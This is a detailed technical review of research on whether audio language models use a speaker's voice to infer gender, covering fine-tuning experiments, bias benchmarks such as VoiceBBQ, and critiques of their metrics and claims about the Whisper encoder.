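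To rule out errors in identifying gender, the researchers then looked only at recordings for which a model had named the speaker's gender correctly. They compared the model's answers to the second question when given the audio with its answers when given a written caption stating the gender instead.

| Model | Names the gender | Further step, from the audio | Further step, from a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
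| Qwen2-Audio | 88.0% | 49.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 48.1% | 91.3% |
| DeSTA2 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 98.6% |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 1.5 Pro could name the gender and could often reason from it in writing, but they failed to do both at once. DeSTA2 could do both, so not all audio models have this limitation. Qwen2-Audio also did better when paired with the text model Llama 3.1. Qwen2-Audio described each recording in writing, Llama 3.1 answered from the description and a transcript, and the combination scored 79.6% on the further step.

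These questions were written around the speaker's gender, but when a user asks about iron intake, the voice is the only cue to gender. To test whether models use that cue unprompted, Yang, Wang and colleagues asked 100 questions, each in a male and a female voice, whose answers should differ for men and women because of biology or religious and cultural norms. They excluded topics such as fashion and beauty, which could reward stereotyped answers. GPT-4.1 classified each reply as suited to the speaker's gender, suited to the other gender, or general.

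Qwen2.5-Omni adapted its reply correctly for 15.0% of the recordings and Kimi-Audio for 12.5%. The two published scores imply that about 5% and 4% of their replies, respectively, suited the wrong gender, and that at least 80% of each model's replies were general. Kimi-Audio did much better at naming gender in the podcast clips, where it scored 94%. The comparison is rough because the languages and recordings differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

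The low scores mean that models seldom use the speaker's voice without being prompted, which isn't always a fault. A reply that gives the iron requirement for both women and men scores zero here, and would also count against a model on Choi and colleagues' overlap score.

### Training a model to use the voice

Yang, Wang and colleagues wanted models to use the speaker's traits more often, and they chose which layers to train based on their probing results. They trained layers 0 to 14, which include both the layers where gender is easy to detect and the layers that process meaning. They kept the speech encoder and the later layers fixed.

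GPT-4.1 wrote 1,500 training questions each for age, gender and emotion. Two synthetic voices that differed in the relevant trait (a man's and a woman's, for example) read each question, and GPT-4.1 wrote a suitable reply to each version. Because the words in both versions are identical, the model can produce the right reply only by using the voice.

The researchers also attached temporary classifiers to layer 14. One predicts whether a question concerns age, gender or emotion, and others predict the speaker's trait within that category. Training minimises

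L = L(reply) + 0.5 × [L(category) + L(trait)],

where each L is a measure of error. The last two terms penalise the model if its vectors at layer 14 don't reveal what kind of trait matters and which one the speaker has. The classifiers are unnecessary once training is over, and the researchers discard them. Other researchers have tried the opposite, training models to remove gender information.

After training, both models adapted 96.5% of their replies to the speaker's gender, close to the 98.5% that GPT-4.1 achieved when it received the gender in writing. Their general helpfulness fell by about one point out of 100 on a separate benchmark.

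Part of Kimi-Audio's gain depended on familiar voices. It reached 96.5% on voices from the same Google synthesiser that supplied the 19 voices for the gender training. The researchers also tested the same questions with ten new voices from another synthesiser, Typecast, and with OpenAI voices that had appeared in training only with questions about emotion.

| Trained model | Google voices | New Typecast voices | OpenAI voices from the emotion training |
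|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 96.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

Kimi-Audio still did far better than the 12.5% it scored before training, but it seems to have partly learned which voices go with which replies. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to Kimi-Audio's weaker gender signal, which fits the faster decline in their probe's accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni kept much more of its gain. The test included no recordings of real people, so either model could do worse with actual callers.

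The 96.5% score is also somewhat circular. GPT-4.1 wrote the training questions and the model replies, then judged the results, so the score partly measures how well the models learned GPT-4.1's idea of what men and women should hear. For every gender question in the main test, the researchers wanted men and women to get different answers. They did not report whether the trained models also began giving them different answers when gender is irrelevant, such as when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation.

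## A test of when gender should and should not change the answer

In September 2025, Choi and colleagues tested six audio models on questions where the speaker's gender should change the answer and questions where it should not. They call the results paradoxical because the models favoured male-typed options when the options matched gender stereotypes, but hardly responded to the speaker's gender when the correct answer depended on it. They blame the Whisper speech encoder for the preference for male-typed answers.

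The results are good evidence that these models made little or no use of the speaker's gender. Most of the models do prefer male-typed answers, but that preference has little to do with the speaker's voice, and the argument that Whisper causes it is weak.

### Questions, voices and models

The 1,151 questions fall into three categories.

| Category | Questions | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
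| Gender-independent | 402 | "Recommend a movie for me" | An action-packed film, or a character-driven story |
| Gender-stereotypical | 449 | "After a lengthy presentation outlining the terms" | The speaker opens a briefcase and offers a firm handshake, or takes out colour-coordinated folders and highlighters |
| Gender-dependent | 300 | "What are my primary gonads?" | Testes, or ovaries |

Each gender-independent question offers two options for a recommendation about trips, restaurants, films, books, electronics or groceries, and neither option is right or wrong. Choi and colleagues consider the options unrelated to gender, which is debatable for the film example because many people associate action films with men. Even if the options are related to gender, a model that gives men and women different recommendations still fails the test.

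The gender-stereotypical items come from the Spoken StereoSet dataset. The example above, like the item about the new neighbour, is the start of an anecdote, and the model chooses a continuation.

The gender-dependent questions cover anatomy, chromosomes, family terms, titles and the rules of international sport, with answers from sources such as the Cleveland Clinic, the World Health Organization and FIFA. The questions are meant to be realistic ones for a voice assistant, but few people would need to ask some of them, such as what gonads they have. Unrealistic questions can still test whether a model uses the speaker's voice, though they are a poor guide to how often real users would get a wrong answer.

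A program called Kokoro generated the eight synthetic voices. Two of the male voices and two of the female voices have American accents and the others have British ones, so accent doesn't differ systematically between the genders. Each model received the question as audio and the two options as text, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of one option. Six models each answered 9,208 clips, for a total of about 55,000 answers.

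All six models belong to the LLaMA-Omni family, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *LLaMA-Omni* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which has a Whisper encoder and uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as its backbone, with 8 billion parameters (8B). *LLaMA-Omni 2* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the other five, which are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. Choi and colleagues chose the family because it let them compare models of different sizes with nearly the same design.

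These models are small, and some are weak. On a set of spoken trivia questions, the 0.5B version of LLaMA-Omni 2 answered 45.7% correctly and the 14B version answered 73.0%. The results may not apply to larger commercial models, or to audio models with different encoders and training.

### How much the answers differed between men and women

Suppose that all four male voices get option M on some question, while three female voices get M and one gets F. The overlap between the two groups is then

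J = (min(4, 3) + min(0, 1)) / (max(4, 3) + max(0, 1)) = (3 + 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

A different answer for one voice out of eight therefore lowers J from 1 to 0.6. If two, three or four voices differ in the same direction, J falls to 0.33, 0.14 or 0. Choi and colleagues average J over all the questions in a category. On gender-dependent questions, a model that used gender perfectly would score 0 and one that ignored the voice would score 1.

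| Model | J, gender-independent | J, gender-stereotypical | J, gender-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 0.5B | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 3B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 14B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The J scores on gender-dependent questions range from 0.83 to 0.94, far closer to 1, the score of a model that ignores gender, than to the score of a model that uses it. Even the gap between these scores and 1 may have nothing to do with gender. When a model barely prefers one option to another, a small difference between two recordings, such as the pacing, can change its answer. If that happens with a male voice and not with a female one, J falls.

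The gender-independent questions show roughly how much of this noise to expect. The 7B and 14B models scored 0.95 on those questions and 0.94 on the gender-dependent ones, so there is no sign that they used gender. LLaMA-Omni 8B and the 3B model varied more on the gender-dependent questions, where their scores were 0.11 and 0.07 lower. Their 95% confidence intervals for the two categories don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drops.

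Another of the study's experiments makes it doubtful that those two models were using gender even a little. Choi and colleagues used voice conversion to make all the recordings ambiguous in gender. The two classifiers that had been right about more than 99% of the original voices were right about roughly 54% and 47% of the converted ones, close to guessing. If gender had caused the extra variation, J on the gender-dependent questions should have risen towards 0.94. It barely changed, going from 0.83 to 0.82 for LLaMA-Omni 8B and from 0.87 to 0.88 for the 3B model. The converted voices may have kept a trace of gender that the classifiers missed, but a simpler explanation is that the models had weaker preferences on these questions, so small differences in sound changed more of their answers.

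Choi and colleagues don't report how often each speaker got the correct answer to a gender-dependent question, which is the figure that supporters of the context view would most want. However, J puts a limit on it. For one question, let d be the number of male voices that get the male answer minus the number of female voices that get it. If every voice gets one of the two options, then

J = (4 − |d|) / (4 + |d|) and accuracy = ½ + d/8.

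Average accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − J/2. For LLaMA-Omni 8B, with a J of 0.83, the limit is about 59%. For the 7B and 14B models it is 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Actual accuracy is probably lower, because a model reaches the limit only if every difference is in the right direction and involves all eight voices.

Low accuracy could mean that a model can't detect the speaker's gender, can't match each answer to a gender, or can do each separately but not together. Choi and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause by asking the models to name the speaker's gender or by adding "I'm a woman" to the question, but they didn't run either check.

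The models' training didn't link replies to the speaker's gender. For the first LLaMA-Omni's training data, Fang and colleagues had a large text model write the replies and a synthesiser read each instruction in a randomly chosen male or female voice, so the reply didn't depend on the voice. The training data for LLaMA-Omni 2 had a greater variety of voices, but its replies also came from text alone. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that LLaMA-Omni 2 can't adapt the style of its spoken replies to cues such as emotion in the user's voice, because they trained it only on ordinary dialogue. A model trained this way could detect a speaker's gender accurately and still answer as if it were reading a transcript.

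### The preference for male-typed answers

The second measure, the preference Δ, is the share of male-typed answers minus the share of female-typed answers, excluding refusals. A Δ of 0 means the model chose both types equally often. LLaMA-Omni 8B chose the male-typed option on 69% of the gender-stereotypical questions and the female-typed option on 31%, so its Δ was 0.38.

The 0.5B model had the largest preference, 0.62, and chose the male-typed option 81% of the time. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models scored 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17. The 3B model scored 0.04, with a p-value of 0.433, meaning that a preference at least this large would turn up about 43% of the time in a model with no real preference. The results support a statistically significant male-oriented preference in five of the six models, although Choi and colleagues write that all of them had one.

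Δ doesn't isolate the effect of the voice. Consider a model that is completely deaf to voices and picks the male-typed option 69% of the time for everyone. Its Δ is

0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38,

exactly the score of LLaMA-Omni 8B. Now consider a model that gives every man the briefcase and every woman the coloured folders. Half of its answers are male-typed and half are female-typed, so its Δ is 0. The model with the worst possible voice-triggered bias gets a perfect score, and the one with no voice-triggered bias gets a bad one.

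The formula that Choi and colleagues give for Δ is slightly different. It compares how often male voices get the male-typed option with how often female voices get the female-typed one. Both imaginary models score the same under this version too. But if the published rates follow the formula, they contain some useful information, because

P(M | male voice) + P(F | female voice) = 1 + P(M | male voice) − P(M | female voice).

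If the two published rates add up to more than 1, the excess is the effect of the voice. For all six models, on both stereotypical and gender-dependent questions, they add up to exactly 1.00. Either the voice had no net effect, or the rates combine the answers to male and female voices, which would hide any effect. The second seems more likely, since a little random variation between the voices should have produced a sum of 0.99 or 1.01 somewhere.

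The overlap scores are more informative here because, on any question, male and female voices can differ by at most 1 − J in how often they get the male-typed option. At 0.5B, J was 0.96 on the stereotypical questions, so the average gap was at most 4 percentage points. Since the model chose the male-typed option for 81% of all voices, it must have done so for at least 79% of the female ones. LLaMA-Omni 8B had a lower J of 0.87, but it must still have given female voices the male-typed option at least 62% of the time, so both models gave mostly male-typed continuations to women as well as men.

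The results with converted voices support this. After Choi and colleagues made the speakers' voices ambiguous in gender, no model's Δ on the stereotypical questions changed by more than about 0.03. They conclude that the pattern may be unrelated to the speaker's gender, and the evidence backs them. A preference that is the same for men, women and ambiguous voices may be content-triggered bias or a result of the test's format, but it is not voice-triggered bias.

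On gender-dependent questions, Δ ranged from −0.19 to 0.13, and Choi and colleagues count the lack of a consistent preference as a failure to take gender into account. But a model that answered all of these questions correctly would also have a Δ of 0, because half the voices are male, and so would a model that answered at random. The argument that the models ignored gender therefore depends on J.

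### A third option and free answers

Forcing a choice between two options might hide a model's uncertainty, so Choi and colleagues also ran the version with "Cannot be determined" as a third option. The 14B model chose it for 63% of gender-dependent questions, 36% of stereotypical ones and 9% of gender-independent ones. The 1.5B and 3B models also chose it most often for gender-dependent questions (24% and 45%), but LLaMA-Omni 8B chose it for only 3% of them.

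The third option had a surprisingly large effect on the stereotypical questions.

| Model | Δ with two options | Δ with the third option |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.38 | −0.32 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 0.5B | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 3B | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 14B | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |

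In the figures Choi and colleagues published, the preference for male-typed options was lower than before in five models and unchanged in the sixth, although they write that it was higher. Only the 0.5B and 1.5B models still had a significant male-typed preference.

After the researchers added a third option, LLaMA-Omni 8B went from clearly preferring male-typed answers to preferring female-typed ones almost as clearly. The model chose the third option only 10% of the time on these questions. Even if all of those answers had previously been male-typed, that shift alone would have left about 59% of answers male-typed and 31% female-typed, so many must have switched directly from male-typed to female-typed. A stable association between the speaker and male stereotypes would not produce this reversal.

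Choi and colleagues also tested free-form answers by dropping the instruction to reply with a letter. They say this version listed no options, but the prompt in their appendix still lists both, so it's unclear how free the answers were.

Free answers can't be counted like letters, so a small language model scored their overlap by turning sentences into vectors and comparing their meaning. The scores for gender-dependent questions ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 and were highest for the largest model. This suggests that men and women got similar replies, but it's weaker evidence than the letter counts. A similarity model would probably rate "You have XX chromosomes" and "You have XY chromosomes" as very similar because the sentences are nearly identical, even though one is right and the other wrong.

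The researchers also used rules to sort the free-form answers to gender-dependent questions into male, female or neither. Between 58% and 79% were neither, depending on the model, and the rest did not lean significantly toward male or female. The "neither" group is hard to interpret because it would include both answers that covered each sex and answers that missed the point of the question.

### Whether Whisper causes the preference

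To find out where the male-typed preference comes from, Choi and colleagues gave the same questions as text to the audio models' backbone language models. If an audio model simply inherited its preference from its backbone, the two models' preferences should match.

| Audio model | Δ of the backbone, typed questions | Δ of the audio model, spoken questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.02 | 0.38 | +0.36 |
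| LLaMA-Omni 2 0.5B | −0.29 | 0.62 | +0.91 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 3B | −0.22 | 0.04 | +0.26 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.22 | +0.11 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 14B | −0.15 | 0.17 | +0.32 |

Three of the backbones preferred female-typed options, two preferred male-typed ones, and Llama 3.1 was neutral. Choi and colleagues reason that if the backbones differ but the audio models all lean the same way, the cause must be something the audio models share, and they name the Whisper encoder. They suggest that it produces "male-oriented" vectors that outweigh the backbone's tendencies. They cite studies that found Whisper transcribes men more accurately than women. Whisper was trained on speech collected from the web, and they also cite studies that found men are mentioned more often than women on the internet in connection with people in general.

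The comparison shows that the audio models didn't simply inherit their preferences from their backbones. At 0.5B, the preference shifted sharply, from −0.29 to 0.62. But the changes are less uniform than the argument requires. The 1.5B model became less male-oriented than its backbone, and the 3B model ended up with no significant preference. If each of the six models had been equally likely to move in either direction, there would still have been about an 11% chance that at least five would move towards male-typed answers. Five of the models also come from one family with the same training data, so they provide little independent evidence.

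Whisper is also only one of several things the audio models share and the backbones lack. All six have an adapter of the same design, which joins encoder vectors in groups of five and passes them through a small network. Adapters can affect how a model handles gender, as Fucci and colleagues found in translation systems that defaulted to the masculine.

A bigger problem is that the language model inside each audio model no longer matches the backbone it is compared with. Fang and colleagues kept Whisper fixed when they trained LLaMA-Omni, but they trained the adapter and the language model together, with three passes over 200,000 spoken instructions. They did the same for LLaMA-Omni 2. An audio model therefore differs from its original backbone in its input, its added adapter and its altered language model.

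This training could have given the six models a common preference. The instructions for the first LLaMA-Omni came from two public text collections. Llama-3-70B, a much larger text model, rewrote them to sound spoken and wrote short replies. Fang and colleagues then extended this dataset into conversations for LLaMA-Omni 2, using the newer Llama-3.3-70B. All six audio models therefore learned from text written by closely related models, on largely the same topics. If those replies favoured male-typed content, the audio models could have learned the same preference even if Whisper contributed nothing. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but the explanation fits the results at least as well.

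The training may also have affected how often the models committed to an answer. When the third option, "Cannot be determined", was available, Llama 3.1 chose it for 38% of the typed gender-dependent questions, while LLaMA-Omni 8B chose it for 3% of the spoken ones. Three rounds of training on short, direct replies might well cause that difference, but it's hard to see why male-oriented vectors would.

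Researchers have looked inside speech translation models more closely. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) traces a masculine bias to the part of the model that predicts text, and finds that the sound of the voice can override it. Translation models differ from chatbots, but this is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the Whisper explanation.

#### The order of the options

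In every example Choi and colleagues give of a stereotypical or gender-dependent question, the male option comes first: the barbecue before the recipes, the briefcase before the folders, testes before ovaries. They don't mention alternating the order, and their prompts list option A and then option B. If the male-typed option was always A, a model that tended to choose A regardless of content would appear biased toward male stereotypes.

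An audio model can favor different answer positions than its text backbone does. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, found position bias in all six audio models they tested, and the biases of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B clearly differed from those of a text-only Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

Something similar seems to have happened in LLaMA-Omni 8B. On the gender-independent questions, it chose the same option as Llama 3.1 only 36% of the time, and its chance-corrected agreement was −0.08. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. With two options, chance agreement falls this far below 50% only if one model favours A and the other favours B. These questions have no male-typed option, so the two models must have had opposite position biases, unless the first option happened to be a similar kind of recommendation each time.

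Another result suggests that the options, or the labels on the answers, may have been swapped at some point. The 7B model gave the same answer as its backbone on 80% of gender-independent questions. After the researchers added the option "Cannot be determined", agreement fell to 24%, even though the audio model chose that option only 1% of the time. Adding an option the model rarely chooses should not reverse most of its answers, but swapping A and B in one of the two sets of results would lower agreement to about this level.

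Option order probably isn't the whole explanation. If the male option came first in both categories, a model with a strong preference for A should have favoured male answers in both, but the 0.5B model had a Δ of 0.62 on stereotypical questions and only 0.08 on gender-dependent ones. Other researchers can't easily check whether the order differed between the categories, because the paper doesn't link to the dataset and no later version seems to have appeared.

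#### Evidence against the Whisper explanation

Two of the study's results are difficult to reconcile with a male-oriented encoder. Whisper processes only the recording, and the language model receives the options as typed text, so the encoder's vectors for each clip were the same as in the first test when Choi and colleagues added the third option. Yet LLaMA-Omni 8B's preference went from 0.38 to −0.32. The reversal therefore arose after the encoding step. Whisper might still contribute, but not strongly enough to impose a male-typed preference on the backbone regardless of the prompt.

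The other difficulty comes from the gender-dependent questions. If Whisper's vectors made every speaker seem male, the models should have given most people the male answers, such as that they had testes and XY chromosomes. But three of the six models showed no significant preference on these questions, two gave the female answers more often, and only the 7B model gave the male ones more often, by 57% to 43%. Whisper might instead convey a vaguer association with male topics, which affects anecdotes about briefcases but not facts about anatomy. Choi and colleagues don't propose a way to detect this, and they didn't examine the encoder's vectors.

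Whisper's better accuracy on male speech also does little to support the argument. If the encoder processed women's speech less accurately, the preference should differ between male and female voices, but in this study it was nearly the same for both.

Choi and colleagues also suggest that larger language models are better at counteracting the bias of the Whisper encoder, which stays unchanged during training, so the language model has to adjust to it. The 0.5B model did have the strongest preference, but the 3B model had a weaker one than the 7B or the 14B. They also attribute the difference between LLaMA-Omni 8B and LLaMA-Omni 2 to the backbone alone, but the two generations were trained differently too. LLaMA-Omni 2 learned from conversations of up to five turns instead of single exchanges, with different synthetic voices and a higher learning rate.

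Some fairly simple experiments could settle most of this. Researchers could type the questions into the retrained language model from LLaMA-Omni, bypassing Whisper and the adapter. If the male-typed preference remained, the encoder is not needed to produce it. They could also run every question twice, swapping A and B the second time, to measure how much of Δ is position bias. The most expensive test would be to train two audio models on the same data with the same backbone, one with Whisper and one with a different encoder.

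## Whether the bias comes from the words or from the voice

The models that Choi, Seol and colleagues tested preferred male-typed answers whoever was speaking, so the cause was probably the words or the format of the test. Other researchers have compared the effects of words and voice more directly, and their results depend on what the question is about. The narrator's voice makes little difference when a model answers questions about people in a story, but when the model has to describe the speaker, a male or female voice often affects its answer more than a male or female name does in text. When the words suggest one gender and the voice another, some models follow the words and others follow the voice.

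### BBQ and its bias score

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains 58,492 written questions about people from stereotyped groups. Of these, 5,672 are about gender identity, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024).

Each item has a short context, a question and three options. In an invented example, the context is "A man and a woman joined an advanced maths class" and the question is "Who was bad at maths?" The options are the man, the woman and "Can't be determined". The context is ambiguous because it gives no reason to choose either person, so the third option is correct. A model that picks the woman is probably relying on a stereotype.

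The disambiguated version adds the missing facts: "The woman had won prizes for algebra, but the man needed a tutor." The correct answer is then the man. Other versions give the prizes to the man, and BBQ also asks the opposite question ("Who was good at maths?"). The correct answer is meant to match the stereotype in about half of the disambiguated items.

The bias score for disambiguated items is

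s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "can't be determined") − 1.

Researchers calculate the bias score s from the answers other than "can't be determined". It is 1 if all of these answers match the stereotype, −1 if they all contradict it, and 0 if the two are equally common. For ambiguous items, researchers multiply s by (1 − accuracy), so a model that seldom guesses gets a score near zero. If, out of 100 answers to ambiguous questions, 60 are "can't be determined", 30 match the stereotype and 10 contradict it, then s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2.

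There is an easier way to think about the disambiguated score. Let a₁ be a model's accuracy when the correct answer matches the stereotype, and a₂ its accuracy when the correct answer contradicts it. If the two kinds of item are equally common and the model always names a person, the share of stereotyped answers is ½a₁ + ½(1 − a₂), and therefore

s = a₁ − a₂.

So the score is a gap in accuracy. In BBQ's original tests, text models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on gender items when the facts matched the stereotype, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.05.

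### From text to speech

*Listen and Speak Fairly* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) made an early spoken version of BBQ's gender items. Six synthetic voices, three male and three female, read the contexts, while the questions and answer options stayed in text. It compared audio models with their backbone language models, which answered from a Whisper transcript.

The most obvious change was that most of the audio models chose "unknown" less often than their backbones when the context was too ambiguous to give an answer. On items about men and women, Qwen-Audio correctly chose "unknown" 1.75% of the time, compared with 57% for its backbone. The larger version of the audio model SALMONN did so 19% of the time, compared with 55% for its backbone, but the smaller version chose "unknown" more often than its backbone. Lin, Lin and colleagues suspect that training caused the drop, because nearly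 every training example had a definite answer.

The guesses didn't all lean in one direction. On disambiguated items, Qwen-Audio scored 0.05 and WavLLM −0.18, so WavLLM's answers went against the stereotype more often than they matched it. *Listen and Speak Fairly* tests only content-triggered bias. It uses the variation among the six voices to calculate margins of error and doesn't compare male voices with female ones.

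Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) added that comparison in *VoiceBBQ*. Their team overlaps with the one behind the test in the previous section. They converted all 58,492 contexts into speech in 16 voices from the Kokoro synthesiser, four for each combination of gender and accent (American or British). This produced 935,872 recordings averaging 13 seconds. A gender classifier identified the intended gender in all of the female recordings and 93% of the male ones. As in the earlier test, the model received the context as audio and the question and options as text.

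The speaker in *VoiceBBQ* is a narrator. In the maths example, the narrator is neither the man nor the woman in the class, so the voice should not affect the answer. Any consistent difference between the answers given to male and female narrators is therefore voice-triggered bias. But the test can't show how a model treats a man or woman who asks about their own life, as users of voice assistants usually do.

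Choi, Oh and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio and the first LLaMA-Omni, and gave written versions of the items to the language models they are built on, Qwen and Llama 3.1. These are their results for disambiguated gender-identity items.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias score | Change when the narrator's gender changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (text) | 82.3% | −0.33 | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.4% | −0.28 | 0.1 points |
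| Llama 3.1 (text) | 63.4% | −0.31 | – |
| LLaMA-Omni | 55.8% | −0.08 | 4.0 points |

If the scores are right, Qwen2-Audio has nearly the same bias as its backbone, and the narrator's voice barely affects its score. LLaMA-Omni has a much smaller bias than its backbone, and the voice affects its score more. It scores −0.101 with female narrators and −0.061 with male ones, which is still a small difference. The formula doubles the share of stereotyped answers, so a difference of 0.040 means that about 2 answers in 100 switched between stereotyped and non-stereotyped.

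The difference is probably not due to just one or two unusual voices. The standard deviation of LLaMA-Omni's score was 0.015 across the eight female voices and 0.018 across the eight male voices. The gap of 0.040 between the two groups is more than twice as large as either, and chance would rarely produce it (a t-test on the published figures gives t ≈ 4.8).

The same check casts doubt on the largest gap in the study. On items that combine race and social class, LLaMA-Omni's score changed by 7.3 points with the narrator's gender, but the standard deviations among voices were 10 and 16 points, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. The figures for this category are also inconsistent. Accuracy is 63.2% for female voices and 37.6% for male voices, so overall accuracy should be close to the average of the two, but it is given as 62.2%.

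### What is wrong with the scores

Every bias score in the *VoiceBBQ* results is negative. Under BBQ's convention, this means all four models contradicted stereotypes more often than they followed them, in all 11 categories. Choi, Oh and colleagues state the same convention but don't discuss this odd result. They write that bias rose in every category for Qwen2-Audio and fell in 7 of 11 for LLaMA-Omni. The published numbers don't show this contrast. On disambiguated items, LLaMA-Omni's score is closer to zero than its backbone's in all 11 categories, and Qwen2-Audio's is closer than its backbone's in 10.

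Some of the reported scores are impossible if the items are balanced. The score is a gap in accuracy, so a model that gets nearly everything right must have a score near zero, no further away than 2 × (1 − accuracy). On the items about race and social class, the Qwen backbone had an accuracy of 99.3%, so its score should be within 0.014 of zero, but the reported score is −0.363. Qwen2-Audio had an accuracy of 94.6%, so its score should be within 0.108 of zero, but the reported score is −0.354.

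The gender-identity scores are possible but hard to believe. For Qwen2-Audio to score −0.28 with an accuracy of 82%, about nine in ten of its errors would have to go against the stereotype. *Listen and Speak Fairly* found that the same Qwen backbone scored 0.02 on disambiguated items about men and women and −0.11 on those about transgender people, neither of which is close to −0.33.

The most likely explanation is a scoring error. The two backbones' disambiguated scores both average −0.31, so about one answer in three counted as stereotyped. A script would give roughly this result if it checked the model's answers against the wrong position in the list of three options. This is a guess, and Choi, Oh and colleagues don't describe the scoring clearly enough to confirm it. In one part of their appendix they say that a language model matched the free answers to options, but in another they describe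 a string-matching program.

The ambiguous scores don't provide a second opinion. In BBQ, they depend on what a model guesses when the context gives no answer. In *VoiceBBQ*, each one is simply the disambiguated score multiplied by (1 − accuracy on ambiguous items). For Qwen2-Audio on gender identity, that is

(1 − 0.133) × (−0.278) = −0.241,

which is exactly the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the other models' scores. If the disambiguated scores are wrong, so are the ambiguous ones.

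Accuracy is safer evidence than the bias scores because it doesn't depend on which answers count as stereotyped. On ambiguous gender-identity items, Qwen2-Audio was right 13% of the time and LLaMA-Omni 25%, so both usually picked a person when they had no basis to. The backbones were slightly worse, at 8% and 17%. Changing the narrator's gender changed the audio models' accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points on the ambiguous items and 1.2 points on the disambiguated ones. The narrator's gender therefore has little effect on how often the models guess, but without reliable bias scores it's unclear how stereotyped the guesses are.

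The voice comparison is also still partly valid. Even a faulty script would give identical answers the same score, so LLaMA-Omni's answers must have changed with the voice, because its scores differed between male and female narrators. This doesn't establish whether the answers became more stereotyped for men or for women.

### Correlations and significance tests

Choi, Oh and colleagues tested whether audio models inherit their biases from their backbones by correlating each model's scores with its backbone's across the 11 categories. For disambiguated items, the correlation was 0.848 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.301 for LLaMA-Omni. They conclude that Qwen2-Audio largely inherited its biases and that training on spoken instructions reshaped LLaMA-Omni's.

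With only eleven categories, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.36 to 0.76 for LLaMA-Omni and about 0.51 to 0.96 for Qwen2-Audio, so the intervals overlap. A correlation also measures whether two models score high and low in the same categories, and an error shared by both sets of scores can produce that pattern. An audio model quite plausibly inherits stereotypes from the text model inside it, but these correlations are weak evidence that it does.

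To test the effect of the voice, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same items. Let b be the number of items that a model gets right only with a female narrator, and c the number it gets right only with a male one. The usual statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and anything above 10.83 at the 0.1% level.

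The published values don't fit this statistic. For LLaMA-Omni, the table marks 122 for gender identity and 200 for socioeconomic status as significant at the 0.1% level, and 88 for race as significant only at the 5% level, but it doesn't mark 233 for race combined with gender as significant. Qwen2-Audio's 70 for gender identity has no mark either, although a true χ² of 70 would be very strong evidence of an effect. The table may instead contain the smaller of b and c, which the Python package statsmodels returns for the exact version of the test. In that case the significance marks could still be right, but the caption's advice to read a higher number as a larger effect would be wrong.

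### Opposite explanations for the two models

Choi, Oh and colleagues expect the speaker's voice to influence LLaMA-Omni less than Qwen2-Audio. LLaMA-Omni's Whisper encoder stays frozen in training and its adapter is simple, so they expect little acoustic information to affect the language model's reasoning. Qwen2-Audio's encoder is trained along with the rest of the model, so they expect it to pass on information about gender and accent.

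The results were the opposite, and the explanation changed too. The revised explanation is that LLaMA-Omni is sensitive to the voice because its frozen encoder passes on speaker characteristics without much change, while Qwen2-Audio isn't sensitive because of its training. Either the original or the revised explanation might be true, but the same design feature can't count as evidence for both. Comparing these two models can't show which is right, because they also differ in backbone, training data and accuracy.

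Banerjee and colleagues found that gender information does reach Qwen2-Audio's backbone, which counts against the second explanation. The typed question and options may outweigh that information. LLaMA-Omni's low accuracy could also explain part of the difference, if it reflects weak preferences between the options.

### When the question is about the speaker

A narrator's voice hardly affects Qwen2-Audio's answers, but the speaker's voice does affect them when the question is about the speaker. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used 1,370 recordings in which men and women of similar age and accent said the same everyday sentences. Of these, 970 were of real people and the rest were synthetic. For each recording, a model chose which of two terms best described the speaker. There were 12 pairs of professions, such as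 lawyer and legal assistant, and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as logical and emotional.

For the text version, the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript that began with "[name] says", using popular American names for men and women. The sentences stayed the same, so the test compares two cues to the speaker's gender, a voice and a name.

The measure is the log odds ratio, which compares the odds that a model picks the male-typed term for a man with the odds that it picks that term for a woman. A value of 0 means no association, and 0.63 means the odds are about 1.9 times as high for men.

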